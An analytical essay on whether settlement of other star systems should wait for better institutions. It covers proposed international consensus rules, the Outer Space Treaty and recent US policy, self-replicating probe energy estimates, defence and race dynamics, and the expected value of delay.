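# Should settlement of other star systems wait until civilization's values and institutions mature?

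## The proposal to wait, and the law that now applies

Extrasolar settlement means sending people, or machines able to build a civilization, to other star systems. It does not include mining asteroids or living on Mars, which are within the solar system. Nobody has attempted it. Five spacecraft, including Voyager 1 and Voyager 2, are on course to leave the solar system, but they cannot build anything and will take tens of thousands of years to pass near another star.

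For most of the space age, the question of who might settle other stars, and under what rules, came up mainly in fiction and a small academic literature. Some researchers now treat it as a question for the coming decades. They expect advanced AI to speed up technology enormously, and they worry that whoever leaves first could decide who holds most of the universe's resources and what values guide their use. They propose delaying departures or allowing them only by international agreement. Others want early, free and decentralized expansion, and a few critics think expansion is dangerous at any date.

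### How AI could bring settlement forward

Interstellar settlement is usually imagined as starting with a self-replicating probe that carries no people. On reaching another star, the probe would use local rock and starlight to build mines and factories, then build copies of itself to send further out. It is also called a von Neumann probe, after the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out in the 1940s how a machine could in principle copy itself. Settlers might follow as data, which the machines would use to run or recreate human minds.

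Such a probe might be very small. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, estimate from the storage density of DNA that two grams of material could hold the synaptic maps of a million people, the genomes of 10,000 species and most of the text on the open web. They see no obvious reason why a "seed" for civilization would have to weigh more than about ten grams. But that figure mostly reflects the mass needed to store information. Nobody has built a machine of any size that turns raw rock into a complete copy of itself, including its computer chips, and the machinery could weigh far more than the instructions.

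Will MacAskill, a philosopher, and Fin Moorhouse work at Forethought, a research group in Oxford that studies how to prepare for advanced AI. Their reason for expecting such probes early is the prospect of an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI does the research that improves AI and other technology, so that progress becomes very fast. They argue for it with a standard equation from growth economics:

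Ȧ/A = αS^λ A^(−β)

Here A is the level of technology, Ȧ/A is its growth rate, S is the number of researchers and α is a constant. The exponent λ, set at 0.75, accounts for the effort wasted when many people work in parallel. The exponent β, set at 2.4, accounts for ideas getting harder to find. In a steady state, technology grows at λ/β times the growth rate of S, so 4% more researchers each year gives 1.25% growth in technology. To fit a century of progress into a decade, technology has to grow ten times faster. S must first jump by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), about 21.5, and then grow by 40% a year for ten years, a further factor of 29. Total research effort therefore has to increase by a factor of roughly 620.

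They compare this with a cautious projection in which AI training runs can grow no larger. Even then, they expect research effort to multiply fivefold each year in the decade after AI matches human researchers, or about ten million times in all. Because research also requires experiments, they raise the requirement from roughly 1,000 times to 10,000, which the projection still far exceeds.

The conclusion is less certain than the gap between those numbers makes it look. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse try a different equation, in which extra researchers soon run out of work they can do in parallel and must wait for experiments that run one after another. Ten million times the effort then raises technological growth from 1.5% a year to 19.6%, compared with the 15% needed to fit a century of progress into a decade. This equation also ignores the growing difficulty of finding ideas. They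 concede that on these assumptions the case "no longer seems clear". The conclusion therefore depends heavily on how far simulation and better experimental design can replace waiting for experiments.

New designs would also need factories, which could multiply rapidly in what MacAskill and Moorhouse call an industrial explosion. Human labour limits how fast industry can grow today, because a second factory needs a second workforce. If AI and dexterous robots could do nearly all of that work, factories could build more factories. If an automated factory can produce another in two years, and three quarters of factories are doing so at any time, the total doubles about every two and a half years. Robots might multiply faster. One that costs $100,000 and works around the clock could earn its owner more than $200,000 a year and pay for itself within six months. The paper acknowledges that these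 are toy calculations, and they leave out permits, politics and shortages of particular parts. But continued doubling would create a strong incentive to expand beyond Earth, which receives less than a billionth of the Sun's output. In space, the industry would need only a small share of its energy to launch probes to other stars.

### From land grabs to a rule for departures

MacAskill and Moorhouse's nearer worry is that the first country or company to reach resources elsewhere in the solar system could turn a temporary technical lead into a lasting advantage. It could do so without fighting anyone or making anyone poorer in absolute terms. They compare this to Russia, a modest tsardom in the mid-1500s that increased its territory fifty-fold by 1900, partly through better military technology. Russia has been through political upheavals since, and they attribute its continuing power largely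 to the land it inherited.

Russia's example shows that a country can keep seized land after the regime that took it has fallen, but one empire is weak evidence that this usually happens. Britain held more land than Russia in 1920 and had lost nearly all of it fifty years later. Much of the difference was due to the inhabitants of Britain's colonies, who wanted the British gone. Asteroids have no inhabitants, so seizures there may last even longer than Russia's example suggests.

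The worry already applies to the launch industry. On a Forethought podcast in November 2026, Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discussed how SpaceX's Starship rocket could give the United States around 99% of global launch capacity, and whether it might then "pull up the ladder" behind it. They also discussed the benefits of industrializing space early, such as securing scarce orbital slots, having more chances to learn by trial and error, and using material that doesn't have to be lifted from Earth.

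Settling other stars raises the fear of lock-in, a state in which a division of power becomes almost impossible to change for a very long time. If a settled star system is much easier to defend than to capture, the initial allocation of stars could last indefinitely. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore suggest an international agreement not to send settling probes beyond the solar system, at least temporarily or without widespread approval. Society could use the time to deliberate with the help of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at almost all intellectual work. In a later section on what to do now, they suggest a rule that extrasolar missions should go ahead only with "a high degree of international consensus".

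Acting early is appealing partly because space lawyers rarely discuss other stars. MacAskill and Moorhouse think negotiators might therefore find such a clause unobjectionable. They also expected major new space agreements by around 2027, based mostly on correspondence with senior international civil servants.

MacAskill listed more options five months later in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025). Governments could ban the ownership or use of certain kinds or quantities of space resources, require multilateral approval, sign non-binding agreements, or promote norms. Any of these measures could be temporary. They could also take an "if... then" form and bind nobody until a trigger occurs, such as the start of an intelligence explosion or the growth of the space economy to 1% of Earth's. For other star systems, he suggests that any new law or treaty include a clause requiring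 international agreement before anyone travels beyond the solar system or claims to own anything there. An alternative clause would allow only missions that others can verify to be scientific.

He warns that nobody has vetted these ideas deeply and that many may be misguided. Partly for that reason, he wants major commitments to expire, perhaps after 20 years, unless someone renews them. He cites as a precedent Intelsat, the multilateral project that built the first global communications satellite network. Its founders signed interim agreements, began negotiating permanent ones five years later and brought those into force four years after that. Starting with temporary agreements helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

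Governments would have to do different things under each proposal. A delay stops everyone from leaving until some date or event. It requires no view on who should own what, but somebody has to be able to stop a launch and somebody has to decide when the delay ends. A licensing rule lets a mission leave once some body has approved it, so governments would argue over who sits on that body and what it may refuse. An advance division settles who gets which resources, or the procedure for sharing them out, and it could operate without a delay. If everyone accepted the shares beforehand, a country would gain little by racing. MacAskill and Moorhouse's consensus rule is formally a licence, but its threshold is so high that a few large states could withhold approval indefinitely, and the rule would in effect be a delay with no end date.

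An advance division is also the hardest of these to write. MacAskill asks whether all people should get equal shares, and how that would treat future generations, digital people, and people who don't value owning a distant star. He has no good answers. He also doesn't expect the world to choose delay. He thinks it reasonably likely that we end up with "seizers keepers", where whoever grabs resources first keeps them indefinitely.

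Doubts about delay date from the start of this discussion. Moorhouse wrote the first version of *Space governance* in 2022 as a profile for 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization. That version already describes fast self-replicating probes and suggests a period of reflection before anyone launches them. But it cautions that serious delays sometimes need "an infeasible amount of multilateral agreement", since companies want profits and states fear that rivals will come to dominate space. Moorhouse saw more promise in deciding early how to allocate property and resolve disputes. He thought agreement about the very long run might be easier than agreement about asteroid mining, because governments care little about such remote gains and can be generous with them. The same indifference might make them careless about keeping such an agreement. The profile also raises the possibility that rules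 written early could lock in a worse system than later generations would devise.

### The case for waiting in five premises

No single author lays out the whole argument in order. Assembled from these works, it runs as follows.

1. **Settlement could come soon and fast.** An intelligence explosion and the industrial growth after it could make self-replicating probes possible within decades, and many probes could leave in a short time. If this is wrong, a rule can do little good yet, and later events may sweep it away.
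2. **Early claims would last.** Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* puts the point in terms of defence: if star systems are easy enough to defend, their first owners could keep them indefinitely. Trade and gifts might move some of them, but the final distribution would still depend heavily on the first one.
3. **Later decisions would be better.** People with more time, better institutions and superintelligent advice would choose more wisely than the first group able to launch. The most ambitious version of this hope is the Long Reflection, a proposed period for working out what is valuable before taking irreversible steps.
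4. **Waiting costs little.** Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of decades, or perhaps of centuries, would forfeit only a tiny share of what settlement could achieve.
5. **A delay can be agreed and enforced without doing worse harm.** States would have to consent and rivals would have to be able to check on one another, and the power that stopped launches must not become a danger of its own.

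The first two premises imply that the decision is urgent and hard to reverse, and someone could accept both and conclude that their own country should hurry. The third and fourth make that urgency a reason to wait. But they concern humanity as a whole, and a government that expects to win a race might agree that waiting is best for everyone and still launch. The argument therefore depends heavily on the fifth premise, to which the present state of space law is directly relevant.

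### What the law provides

The main law that applies is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, whose parties include the United States, Russia and China. Article II forbids national appropriation of outer space, including the Moon and other celestial bodies, by claim of sovereignty, by use or occupation, or by any other means. The article is not limited to the solar system, so as worded it also bars governments from annexing planets of other stars. The drafters probably gave other star systems little thought. Forethought observes that the treaty repeatedly refers to "the Moon and other celestial bodies", as though everything beyond the Moon were an afterthought.

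The treaty does not restrict departure. Article I leaves all states free to explore and use space, and Article VI makes each state responsible for authorizing and supervising its own companies. A private firm that wanted to send a probe to another star would therefore need permission only from its own government. A consensus rule would require wider agreement.

The Moon Agreement of 1979 went further on resources. It declares the Moon and its natural resources the common heritage of mankind, and commits its parties to set up an international regime once exploitation is about to become feasible. This is in effect an "if... then" agreement, but it would be of little help in governing settlement of other star systems, because it covers only celestial bodies within the solar system and has fewer than twenty parties, none of them a leading space power.

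National law has meanwhile moved the other way. The US Commercial Space Launch Competitiveness Act of 2015 allows American citizens to own, use and sell resources that they extract in space. Congress added that it was asserting no sovereignty over any celestial body, so a citizen can own ice mined from a crater but not the crater itself. Luxembourg and the United Arab Emirates have passed their own laws to attract mining companies. The United States and seven partners signed the Artemis Accords, a non-binding set of principles, in 2020, and more than sixty countries have now joined. The Accords also hold that extracting resources does not inherently amount to appropriation under Article II. They cover civil activity on the Moon, Mars, comets and asteroids, but do not address other star systems. China and Russia have not joined and lead a rival lunar programme.

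President Trump then issued *The American Declaration of Freedom in Space* (White House, 2026), a proclamation dated 3 November with a long preamble and one operative sentence. In that sentence he calls everything beyond Earth, both inside and outside the solar system, "the province of all humans" and declares it open to exploration, development, use and a permanent presence by American citizens, consistent with US law and the country's international obligations. The preamble is much bolder. It refers to settlement, which the operative sentence does not mention, and to "American space superiority for all eternity". It also contains a first-mover argument: "The nation that leads in space will shape the future of humanity".

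The proclamation has little legal force. Smith (2026), in *Trump Issues "American Declaration of Freedom in Space"*, notes that it offers aspirations for the very long term but no direction or funding. Scott Pace, who ran the National Space Council in Trump's first term, told her that calling space the province of all humans fits the Outer Space Treaty and does not make space a global commons in the legal sense. Cowing (2026), in *Presidential Outer Space Proclamation*, asked what the words do that treaties had not already done decades ago. They appear to change nothing about ownership, since Trump claims no star or planet and the reference to international obligations leaves Article II unchanged.

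The proclamation matters more as a statement of policy. The US government, which has the largest launch capacity, has announced that it means to lead the settlement of space beyond the solar system, and has mentioned no need for anyone else's consent. An editorial in the Chinese-language newspaper Sing Tao Daily (星島日報), *星島社論 規則由先行者書寫 圈地圈上天* (2026), also noted the missing plan and budget, but took the proclamation as a sign that Washington intends to dominate the making of space rules. Its headline says roughly that those who go first write the rules. A later president could withdraw the proclamation as easily as Trump issued it.

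New binding law looks unlikely in the near term. Sandler (2025), in *Governing Outer Space*, finds no viable way at present to turn even widely accepted norms, such as those on clearing debris, into binding international law. He also says no spacefaring nation would accept supranational supervision of its space activities, which is close to what a strong licensing rule would require. The United Nations committee on outer space now has more than 100 members and works by consensus. Its technical subcommittee ended its 2026 session with only a procedural report, and Space4Peace's *Is COPUOS at a turning point?* describes how disputes over longstanding language strain consensus. This record weakens MacAskill and Moorhouse's hope that a clause on other stars might pass without much resistance, but such a clause could still prove easier to agree on than debris rules because nobody yet has money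 at stake.

Existing law bars any state party from claiming other star systems as territory, but leaves undecided most of what a settler would do there. The American distinction between taking material and owning the place makes sense for a few tonnes of lunar ice. But a self-replicating probe might take the whole place apart, and no court has said whether that would count as permitted use or as appropriation by use. Article VIII gives a state continuing jurisdiction over the spacecraft it registers, but copies that a probe built from another star's asteroids would not have been launched from Earth, and no government would have registered them. A settlement that declared itself independent would not be a party to the treaty. Any party may also withdraw on one year's notice, and no probe could reach even the nearest star in less than four years, so a government bound by Article II at launch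 might no longer be bound when its machines began to build.

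## Would early claims be fast, lasting and peaceful?

People who claim that settlement could be fast usually cite *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013), a paper about the much longer journeys to other galaxies. Armstrong and Sandberg, then both at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, worked out what it would take to send self-replicating probes to every galaxy that a probe can still reach. They wanted to show that if humans could do this, aliens could too, which makes it more puzzling that we see no aliens.

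### From Mercury to other galaxies

The first step is to collect energy. Armstrong and Sandberg propose taking Mercury apart to build a Dyson swarm, a vast number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun. Half the planet's mass, spread over a sphere the size of its orbit, would come to 3.9 kilograms per square metre, enough for an iron sheet half a millimetre thick.

Dismantling Mercury starts with one square kilometre of solar collectors on its surface. The collectors turn a third of the sunlight that reaches them into usable power, a tenth of that power launches material into space, and half of the material is good enough for new collectors. On these assumptions, each square kilometre of collector launches enough material in a year to make more than a hundred others. Turning the rock into collectors and moving them into orbit is the slowest step, and is assumed to take five years. Mercury would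 be gone after 31 years, with most of it removed in the last four.

This model tracks energy but leaves out the mines and refineries, which would have to multiply about as fast as the collectors. To account for them, Armstrong and Sandberg make a general assumption that machines will eventually be able to do any task without human help. Their paper supports the idea that very little time might pass between having the technology and using it. It is not evidence that settlement is only decades away, because they expected AI and self-replicating machines "over the next few millennia". The claim that settlement is decades away depends on the intelligence explosion.

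Next comes the launch. Fixed launchers, such as coilguns that accelerate objects with magnetic fields, would send the probes off at an assumed efficiency of 50%. Stopping is harder, because nobody has built a launcher at the other end and the probe must carry its own rocket. The relevant equation is

Δv = c tanh[(I/c) ln(m₀/m₁)]

Here Δv is the change in speed, c is the speed of light, m₀ is the mass before braking and m₁ is the mass that arrives. I measures the push the fuel gives, and I/c is about 0.04 for nuclear fission, 0.08 for fusion and 0.57 for antimatter. The mass needed before braking rises steeply with speed. A fission rocket needs 31 tonnes to stop a 30-gram payload from half the speed of light, and 32 million tonnes to stop it from 80%.

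The 30-gram figure is the mass of the replicator, the part that copies itself. Armstrong and Sandberg chose it partly by comparison with an acorn, which weighs about a gram and grows into an oak. Their upper limit was a 500-tonne design from 1980. After landing, the replicator would build another Dyson swarm and launch probes at the other stars in its galaxy. Two or three generations of probes could reach nearly every star.

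Faster probes can reach more galaxies, because the expansion of the universe carries distant ones away. But at 99% of light speed, hitting a grain that weighs about a billionth of a gram releases as much energy as a grenade. Armstrong and Sandberg would therefore send 40 probes to each galaxy if they used the fastest type, and two if they used a slower one.

| Braking method | Launch speed (share of light speed) | Mass per probe | Galaxies reachable | Time to collect energy, 30 g replicator | Same, 500-tonne replicator |
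|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission rocket | 50% | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion rocket | 80% | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter rocket | 99% | 5 kg | 4.13 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |
| No rocket | 99% | 1 kg | 4.13 billion | 24 minutes | 754 years |

### What "six hours" measures

The six hours in the title assume fusion-powered probes. Launching about 1.5 billion of them takes 1.37 × 10³⁰ joules, as much as the Sun emits in an hour. The collectors capture a third of that power and the launchers lose half of what they receive, so a finished Dyson swarm that does nothing else would need six hours to gather the energy. Building the swarm takes decades, and the journeys take up to billions of years. With the 500-tonne replicator, gathering the energy would take more than 11,000 years.

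MacAskill and Moorhouse use a smaller number. They write that accelerating 10 billion one-kilogram probes to 99% of light speed would take less than a minute of the Sun's output. The kinetic energy of one probe is

E = (γ − 1)mc², where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²)

Accelerating a one-kilogram probe to 99% of light speed, where the Lorentz factor γ is about 7.09, takes 6.09 × 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, or about 5.5 × 10¹⁷. Ten billion probes would take 5.5 × 10²⁷ joules, which the Sun emits in about 14 seconds at 3.8 × 10²⁶ joules a second.

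That is a minimum, because it assumes perfect collectors and launchers, one probe per galaxy and no probes lost on the way, and it leaves no mass for a braking rocket. The closest case in Armstrong and Sandberg also uses one-kilogram probes without rockets, which would rely on the expansion of the universe to slow them down, but it sends 40 to each of 4.13 billion galaxies, or 165 billion in total. Launching them takes 9 × 10²⁸ joules, which is the sun's total output for four minutes, or for 24 minutes after counting energy losses in collection and launch. The paper prints the energy per probe ten times too high, but the total is right. With antimatter rockets, the time rises to 2.3 hours.

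Energy is therefore unlikely to be the obstacle, even if these figures are wrong by a factor of a thousand. Armstrong and Sandberg consider their assumptions about dust and rocket efficiency the most vulnerable. The number of probes needed grows exponentially with the density of dangerous dust. They calculate that about 31 probes per galaxy would be enough for one to survive the longest trips, and round up to 40. With ten times as much dust, the same formula gives 31 to the tenth power, or hundreds of trillions. They also concede that dust inside the Milky Way might make direct launches from the Sun unfeasible, and that probes would then need staging points outside the galaxy.

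MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that probes travelling at 99% of light speed could reach the ten closest star systems in around a decade, while most reachable galaxies would take 30 billion years. The departures would be fast, but most claims would not take effect until the probes arrived billions of years later. Almost nothing could catch a probe at that speed, however, so the launch might be the last chance to stop it.

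### Who wins a race

Even a small group might be able to start settling other star systems. Armstrong and Sandberg expect that as energy becomes plentiful, religious groups, space enthusiasts or people fleeing a dominant power could have the means to leave. A government that wanted to prevent this might decide that the best way was to get to every star system first.

Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, considered what happens when two such groups compete. He assumes that they can convert matter into energy perfectly. If a group turns a fraction f of its resources into probes and spends the rest on launching them, the probes travel at

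v = c√(1 − f²)

A group that spends half its resources on building probes can send them at 87% of light speed. A rival with twice the resources can build the same mass of probes with a quarter of its resources, which leaves more to accelerate them, so its probes reach 97%. They arrive 12 years earlier over a distance of 100 light years, and the rival can arrive first at every destination. Sandberg concludes that the richer side completely pre-empts the poorer one, unless the poorer side surprises it.

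The poorer group might be able to surprise its rival by sending a few very fast probes to the best targets, which works if the rival doesn't notice and respond. Dust and heat also limit how fast a probe can safely go, and once both sides reach that limit, extra resources don't make their probes any faster. Sandberg thinks this makes launching first more tempting.

But leaving first is sometimes a mistake, because a later, faster probe arrives earlier if the delay is shorter than the travel time it saves. Over a billion light years, even a speed gain of one part in a billion is worth waiting a year for. Sandberg also describes a group with 80% of a solar system's resources that takes 240 years to travel directly to a target 200 light years away. Its poorer rival would take 361 years to go directly, but only 214 if it first settles nearby stars and uses their resources to launch again. The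 richer group could have done the same, so the example mainly shows that leaving early is a poor substitute for having more resources.

These results are about who arrives first. Sandberg assumes that the winner keeps what it reaches, because an owner could destroy its resources rather than surrender them, and an invader would then use up a lot of its own resources and gain nothing. This should deter an invader who wants resources, but perhaps not one who wants to eliminate the owner.

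### Could the settlers' values last as long as their claims?

Settlers' successors could keep the original claims while coming to hold entirely different values. Early settlement would matter more if founders could also fix what their successors do with the stars. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that founders could do this with artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do the intellectual work humans do. They think institutions built on AGI could pursue almost any set of values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

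The first step is to store the values exactly. A written constitution is open to reinterpretation, but founders could store a digital mind, such as an AI or an emulation of a human brain, and consult it in disputes. Digital copies can be exact, and error correction can keep them that way. Suppose that between checks each copy of a given bit has a one in 1,000 chance of flipping. With three copies and a majority vote, the chance of an error falls to about three in a million, and more copies reduce it further.

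AI would then handle enforcement. Rulers have always depended on officials and soldiers who could change their minds or die. An institution staffed by AI could compare its workers with the stored originals and replace any that had changed. Backups in many places would protect the institution against natural disasters, but a rival with equally advanced technology could still destroy it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman therefore make their strongest claim about an institution backed by most of the world's economic and military power.

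Many writers on space expect distant settlements to drift apart. Messages take years, environments differ, and over enough generations people may become separate species. In Robin Hanson's model of frontier competition, selection also favors whoever spreads fastest. That selection needs many generations of settlements, but Armstrong and Sandberg point out that their plan has as few as two steps between the home civilization and its furthest settlement. This leaves much less opportunity for values to change along the way.

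So founders seem able to choose whether their settlements' values drift, at least if they can build AI that reliably does what they want. If they send people, or AIs free to learn and revise their goals, agreement a million years later would be surprising. If they send exact copies with orders to stay that way, values may hardly drift, but mistakes would hardly be corrected either. Several rival groups could each do this, creating a patchwork of territories with different, fixed values. Its survival would depend on whether neighbours could conquer each other.

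### Taking a star system and wrecking one

MacAskill and Moorhouse think star systems look defence-dominant, meaning that holding one takes far fewer resources than capturing it. Distance gives rivals less reason to fight and increases the resources needed to attack. A defender could also surround its system with dust, which would destroy anything arriving near light speed. Much of their argument depends on defence dominance, but their support for it is thin. They admit in a footnote that they know of no canonical discussion of the question and that popular portrayals tend to favour the attacker.

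Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) adds that invasion ships must carry the fuel they need to stop, a physical constraint that favours the defender. By Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, a fusion rocket that brakes from 80% of light speed needs a launch mass of about 450,000 tonnes for every tonne it delivers. The first settlers need just as much fuel per tonne, but they can land a small payload in an empty system and build up from there, while an invader may face owners who have been building for centuries.

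An attacker who only wants to destroy a target doesn't have to stop there. Lasers are the extreme case because they travel at the speed of light, so the victim can't see the attack coming. But 80,000 Hours explains that a laser beam can't change course after firing. An attacker in the Andromeda galaxy would see the Milky Way as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam would take another 2.5 million years to arrive. The positions of stars are predictable over that time, but a habitat that moves even slightly could be anywhere in an enormous volume.

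Between neighbouring stars the gap is closer to eight years, which still gives a mobile target time to evade an attack. A steady acceleration of a hundred-thousandth of a metre per second squared, about a millionth of Earth's gravity, would move a habitat roughly twice the distance from the Earth to the Sun in that time. Planets can't dodge, however, and huge, thin solar collectors may not be able to either. If the most productive structures are also the easiest to hit, defenders would have to give up much of their output to be safe.

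A settled system could therefore be hard to capture but fairly easy to wreck. Early claims might then last, because nobody else could take them over, but they would not be secure, and peace would depend on deterrence.

Jordan Stone, who works on space governance, argues that whether attackers or defenders have the advantage depends on how long a system has been settled. He expects fights between spacecraft to favour the attacker, so a settler with a lead of only a few years could lose a system before building much there. He thinks this vulnerable period might last 20 years. Once both sides have Dyson swarms, he guesses that an attacker would need five times the defender's effort, or possibly 20 times. Defenders could scatter debris to give early warning and repair damage with local materials, while an attacker 100 light years away would wait a century to learn whether its strike had worked.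 These ratios are a personal judgement, not based on a model, but the distinction between new and mature settlements seems right, and it implies that arriving first is an advantage only if the settler's lead is long enough to get through the vulnerable period.

### Would expansion make war or disaster more likely?

The philosopher Émile Torres thinks the danger of settling space outweighs the benefits. Torres concluded in Nautilus' *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space* (2018) that the probability of annihilation "could actually rise rather than fall". People often defend settling space as protection against human extinction, and Philosophical Disquisitions' *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018) lists this among the main arguments for going.

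Torres draws on Thomas Hobbes's claim that people live in fear of one another when no common power restrains them. Torres expects settlers to diverge into different species with different ideologies, living too far apart for any government to police. They would have immensely powerful weapons and know little about their neighbours' intentions. Even a peaceful civilization might then strike first for fear of being attacked.

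Milan Ćirković, an astronomer, replied to Torres in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* (2019). He accepts that any serious discussion of the human future in space should include the risk of vast suffering, but he considers Torres's Hobbesian picture largely flawed and unpersuasive. He worries more that people will take such scepticism too seriously and so delay or prevent a flourishing future.

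Much of this disagreement depends on the physics of attack. Fear leads to a first strike when striking first can disarm the other side. If settlements can hide, move and rebuild, an attacker mostly makes an enemy, and Torres's argument is much weaker. Distance is less reassuring if a single attack can destroy a civilization. Ćirković's reply works better against staying on Earth forever than against a delay, since someone can believe humanity must eventually leave and still want to wait.

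In *Dark Skies* (2020), the political scientist Daniel Deudney argues that space enthusiasts overlook the largest effect of space technology so far, the ballistic missile. Rockets that pass through space made nuclear war faster and harder to defend against. He expects settlement of the solar system to add hostile new states and new ways to attack Earth, including with asteroids, since anyone who can steer an asteroid away from a planet can also steer one towards it. His case doesn't depend on guesses about interstellar weapons, but most of the danger he describes would arrive before anyone left for another star, so a rule about extrasolar departures would not prevent it.

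Stone fears a disaster that spreads from one star system to all the others. The possible causes he lists include hostile self-replicating machines, a malign superintelligence, and vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the laws of physics that would expand at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. He also lists strange matter (a form of matter that might convert ordinary matter on contact), ideas dangerous enough to topple civilizations, hostile aliens, time travel, faster-than-light travel, and things nobody has thought of. A single such disaster could reach every system, and if one in a million independent systems ever set one off, by malice or by accident, a billion systems would produce about a thousand.

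The multiplication is correct, but it applies only if the disaster is possible. If physics rules out vacuum decay, no number of civilizations can cause it. The overall risk therefore depends mostly on whether anything on the list is real. Stone is about 60% sure that some of these risks are real and would become inevitable under uncoordinated expansion. He estimates that the consensus in the effective altruism community, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, is a roughly 25% chance that such risks are a real problem. Because the universe is expanding, even a catastrophe moving at light speed could never reach galaxies that are far enough away, though it could reach everywhere in the Milky Way.

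### Earlier contests may decide more

Stone doubts that the race to the stars will decide who controls the future. He divides the competition into three stages: control of Earth, probably through AI or self-replicating machines; control of the Sun's energy through a Dyson swarm; and control of the galaxy. He guesses that the first stage will determine about 70% of the long-term future and the second about 30%, leaving almost nothing for the third.

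To show why, he imagines two rivals around 2040. One sends a laser-pushed probe to Alpha Centauri to build a Dyson swarm there. The other builds one around the Sun and soon has far more energy. It could block the lasers, so that the probe never reached full speed or couldn't slow down, and then launch a much larger fleet of its own. Sandberg's model supports this, since the side that starts with more resources usually wins the race.

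Stone thinks a small lead could be decisive within the solar system too. In his version of the growth model, the first mover's collectors cover 80 times their original area after four years. If the first mover began with $500 million, a rival starting four years later would have to spend $40 billion to catch up. A large state could afford that, although it might not be able to build and launch the equipment in time. The assumption that a rival would wait four years is weaker, because any country with the same technology would have strong reason to begin at once. Stone gives only a 20% chance that someone could hide such a project, and not for long. It's also possible that AI-driven growth on Earth would give one country an overwhelming lead before space industry mattered.

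The United States may soon be able to test some of this. Forethought's *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance (with Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson)* (2026) discusses launch capacity, the space-based interceptors planned for the Golden Dome missile defence system, and whether dominance in space could break nuclear deterrence. Parrack expects the country to build that capability but refrain from using it. Rivals could respond with, for example, jamming, hacking, ground-based lasers and strikes on launch sites. A lead in space remains vulnerable as long as it depends on rockets launched from Earth.

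Parrack and Davidson also discuss how these prospects could shape a bargain between the United States and China even if no space race happens. Such a bargain may affect interstellar settlement more than a treaty on settlement would. A power that controlled most of the Sun's energy could decide for itself whether to obey a rule on departures. If several powers kept a share of that energy, each could stop the others' probes while they were still close to home.

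## What waiting would gain and what it would cost

The best-known estimate of how many lives delay would forgo is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He assumes that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that contains the Milky Way, has 10¹³ stars. A computer powered by one star might perform 10⁴² operations a second, and simulating a human brain might take 10¹⁷. The supercluster could then run 10³⁸ minds at once. If each of them lives for a century, every century of delay forgoes 10³⁸ lives. That is about 3 × 10²⁸ a second, which Bostrom rounds up to 10²⁹. For readers who doubt that a person could exist in a computer, he also imagines ten billion biological people around each star, and gets more than 10¹³ lives forgone each second.

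Despite these numbers, Bostrom concludes that a total utilitarian, who wants the largest possible sum of wellbeing, should put safety before speed. Any delay we could realistically cause would lose a tiny share of the total, whereas extinction would lose all of it. If the stars stay usable for T years, a delay of d years loses a share d/T. Bostrom estimates that cutting existential risk (the risk of extinction, or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential) by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years, which corresponds to a T of about a billion.

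The result changes for someone who gives no weight to merely possible people. On this "person-affecting" view, extinction is bad because it cuts lives short, by about 40 years each in Bostrom's estimate. That would be a terrible disaster, but on a scale comparable to poverty or disease. If nobody now alive will ever use the stars, leaving them alone deprives nobody of anything. Bostrom thinks there is at least a 1% chance that some people alive today will live long enough to benefit, perhaps because medicine stops ageing. They might enjoy billions of subjective years, and speed would matter alongside safety, because people would die of old age during any delay.

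Those people urgently need medicine, however, and a rule on interstellar departures need not slow medical progress. Once they had stopped ageing, they could live on the Sun's energy while they waited. The person-affecting case for speed is therefore a much stronger objection to halting technology than to halting probes.

Joseph Gottlieb (2023), in *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, finds a moderate version of the view more plausible, in which creating a happy life counts for something but less than improving an existing one. He cites a calculation that a 1% chance of surviving another billion years, with ten billion people per century, gives an expected 10¹⁵ future people. If each of them counts even a little, the stakes are enormous again.

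### The risk run while waiting

Paul Christiano (2021), in the discussion of *Decoupling deliberation from competition*, guesses that each year of delay loses about a billionth of the reachable value, the same rate that Bostrom's comparison implies. At that rate, waiting 10,000 years would lose one part in 100,000 of that value.

But humanity has to survive the wait. Suppose the background risk of extinction is 0.1% a century. Over 10,000 years, the chance of losing everything is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%, roughly 9,500 times the loss from delay alone. Waiting is worthwhile only if

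(1 − r)ⁿ (1 − s)(1 + g) > 1

r is the extinction risk per century, n is the number of centuries, s is the share of value lost to delay, and g is the proportion by which waiting improves the future. The figures below are illustrative and assume that leaving at once would remove all the risk.

| Length of delay | Value lost to delay alone | Chance of extinction while waiting | Improvement needed to break even |
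|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1 part in 100 million | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 100 years | 1 part in 10 million | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 years | 1 part in a million | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 10,000 years | 1 part in 100,000 | 9.5% | 10.5% |
| 1 million years | 1 part in 1,000 | 99.995% | about 22,000 times as good |

Bostrom's percentage point is worth 10 million years when waiting is safe, but only about a thousand when waiting carries this much risk.

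A risk of 0.1% a century is not an extreme assumption. Gottlieb cites an estimate that humanity has an expected 87,000 more years if it faces only natural threats, which implies a risk of a little over 0.1% a century. That estimate uses an upper bound on natural risk, so the true natural risk is probably lower, but weapons and other human inventions add to the total. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six.

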